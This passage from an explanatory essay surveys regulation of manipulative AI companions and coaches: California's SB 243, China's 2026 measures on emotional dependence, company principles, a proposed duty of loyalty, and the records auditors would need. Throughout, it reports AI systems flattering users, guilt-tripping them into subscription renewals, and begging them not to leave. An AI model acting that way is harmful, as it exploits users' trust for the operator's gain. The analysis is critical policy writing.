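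California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could include Dana's coach. As enacted, it requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

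An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and similar features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. The final law therefore does little to stop a coach from pressuring an adult to renew a subscription. A reminder that the coach is an AI probably wouldn't help much either, as the experiments on flattery suggested.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

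China regulates emotional manipulation more directly, through interim measures on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. Unlike the European ban, this prohibition does not require the harm to be significant.

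Under these rules, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. The companion described earlier that begged people to stay, or pretended to grab their arm, would break that rule. If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must display a reminder that the content comes from an AI. After every two consecutive hours of use, it must also display a reminder of how long the user has been on the service.

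The measures also bar providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or encourage dependence (香港中通社, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026). A regulator could use this rule to question a company's metrics, whereas a rule about chatbot replies would leave the company free to reward whatever kept people talking. But a company could easily deny that it aimed to encourage dependence, and might say it was only trying to improve retention.

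The measures cover only services that simulate a person and provide sustained emotional interaction, and they exclude learning and education services without such interaction. Leo's mathematics tutor would normally be exempt, while Dana's coach would be covered only if its encouragement amounted to continuing emotional support. In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, 张 (2026) asks whether it makes sense to regulate by type of service when a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can also make people dependent. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) also criticise the definitions, and argue that the law should give direct and indirect providers separate duties. Without that distinction, the operator of a coaching app and the developer of its model could each blame the other.

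The fines are very small for a large company: about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations, and up to about $30,000 if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also stop new registrations or order a provider to cease the service, which is a much greater threat. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the providers of the Chinese chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features shortly before the measures took effect. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the measures prompted the suspensions.

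However, the measures also require training data to comply with "socialist core values" and forbid content that violates those values. A user in China may therefore be better protected from a company's attempts to keep them subscribed than from the state's influence over what the companion can discuss.

### What the companies have promised

AI companies have published principles on manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how models should behave, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes what the company should do if a model becomes dangerously capable.

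| Document | Main commitment on manipulation | Limits on the company's own instructions | Limits on the company's own metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own | Some, in OpenAI's consumer products | None specified |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should not manipulate users or give Anthropic's interests special weight in its advice | Claude may refuse unethical requests from Anthropic | None specified |
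| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | The company should assess and reduce severe risks from manipulative capabilities | None specified | None specified |

The Model Spec says that a model can steer people by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. It also tells models not to be sycophantic and to support users' relationships with other people. OpenAI promises that its own customisation of ChatGPT and its other consumer products will not override the document's more important principles, which limits what it can put in system prompts. But the document already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and that rule for the model did not stop OpenAI from launching the flattering GPT-4o update on the basis of good A/B test results.

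In its advertising principles, OpenAI goes further on this point and promises not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. The promise does not cover ratings, return visits or renewals, and optimising for any of these can reward dependence.

Anthropic's constitution sets its firmest limits on operators. They can restrict what Claude does and give it a persona, but they cannot direct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. If the operator of Dana's coach ordered the guilt trip, it would be asking Claude to violate the constitution. The constitution also asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people.

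Claude can follow that rule only if it can tell when it is favouring Anthropic. If training on ratings had made it slightly more inclined to keep people talking, it might see this as ordinary helpfulness. The constitution says that Anthropic has internal mechanisms meant to prevent it from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and that it aims to strengthen them in ways outsiders can trust. The constitution does not say which user-response signals the company may use.

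Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in severe harm at scale. Reaching the threshold should trigger a review and measures to reduce the risk. An AI coach that manipulated a few more users into renewing their subscriptions would fall well below it. The framework focuses on what people could do by misusing a model, so it does not directly restrain how Google itself instructs or rewards its models.

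A company's public promises can acquire legal force in the United States, because breaking a specific promise to consumers may count as deceiving them. OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is specific enough that it could be shown to be false. Anthropic's hope that Claude will care about users' long-term flourishing is much harder to test in court. A short promise about metrics would therefore help regulators more than a long description of a model's character.

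### A duty of loyalty to users

Some legal scholars would go further and require digital companies to put their users' interests first, as the law already requires of lawyers, doctors and other fiduciaries (people who must act loyally for someone who depends on them). In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argues that many online companies should have similar duties. Clients have to reveal sensitive information to their lawyers and usually can't judge the work, so the law forbids lawyers to take advantage of this. Balkin thinks companies that collect personal data and invite people's trust put their users in a comparable position.

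Balkin's proposal is modest in that the duties would depend on the kind of service, and companies could still earn money from data if they did not betray the trust they had invited. It is also meant to address the First Amendment, which restricts US laws that limit speech. The law has long controlled what professionals may do with their clients' information, and Balkin argues that it can treat information fiduciaries similarly.

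The case for a duty of loyalty seems stronger for AI coaches than for the online companies Balkin was writing about, since people ask a coach for advice and tell it things so that it can help them. Such a duty would also address small harms. Courts can make a traditional fiduciary hand over a profit made through a conflict of interest even if the client lost nothing. If the same remedy applied to the operator of Dana's coach, a court would ask whether the operator had used her trust to win the renewal, and she wouldn't have to show that losing €45 was a significant harm.

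Lina Khan and David Pozen object to the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of a typical American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. A second duty, to users, would divide their loyalties whenever users' interests conflict with profits. Khan and Pozen argue that a company whose income depends on capturing attention faces this conflict all the time, whereas a doctor's interests conflict with a patient's only occasionally. They also worry that the proposal would distract from efforts to change the companies' business models or reduce their power.

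Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that a legal duty to users would be compatible with directors' duty to shareholders, because directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law. A company can't justify dumping toxic waste by pointing to its shareholders, for example. Even without a legal conflict, companies would have an incentive to breach the duty to users, so someone would have to watch for breaches.

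The objection about shareholders is also weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so Dana could not do so unless legislators or courts gave her that right.

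### What outsiders would need to see

Any of these rules would be hard to enforce from outside the company, because a developer can steer users through instructions, training or the choice between versions of a product, and each leaves evidence in a different place.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, including old versions | An order to discourage cancellations or favour a plan | Habits that the model acquired in training |
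| Reward signals and their weights | Whether training rewarded ratings, renewals or time spent | How the model learned to earn the reward |
| Results of experiments on users | Which version the company chose, and what it knew about the effects | Effects that the company did not measure |
| Conversation logs | How often the coach pressures people, and whom | Options that the coach never mentioned |

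System prompts are the easiest of these to publish, and xAI has promised to publish Grok's. But an operator could remove every improper instruction from the prompt and still keep the version of a coach that made people doubt themselves. The operator's experiment results are better evidence of what it knew, such as whether the version it launched had raised self-doubt as well as subscription renewals.

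An auditor would need a large number of conversation logs. If severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, the rate Sharma and colleagues found for distorted beliefs, the auditor would have to read about 3,900 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To learn whether a coach manipulates a small group of users, the auditor would need many more conversations, along with any notes the system keeps about its users.

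Those logs also contain some of the most private things people write. To protect users' privacy, researchers could run their analysis on the company's own systems and take away only the totals. They would have to choose the sample and the method themselves, because a company that selected the conversations could leave out the worst ones. Technical audits of the model can add evidence about its tendencies, but they can't replace the company's records of what happened to users.

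Regulators already have some ways to get this material. The FTC can demand internal documents, and the European Commission can require access to general-purpose models. China requires companion services to submit safety assessments that cover user numbers and time spent on the service. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but a small coaching app would be far below that threshold.

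Access also depends on companies keeping the records. If Dana's operator deletes the test results and the losing version of its coach, nobody can later check how the winning version affected its users.
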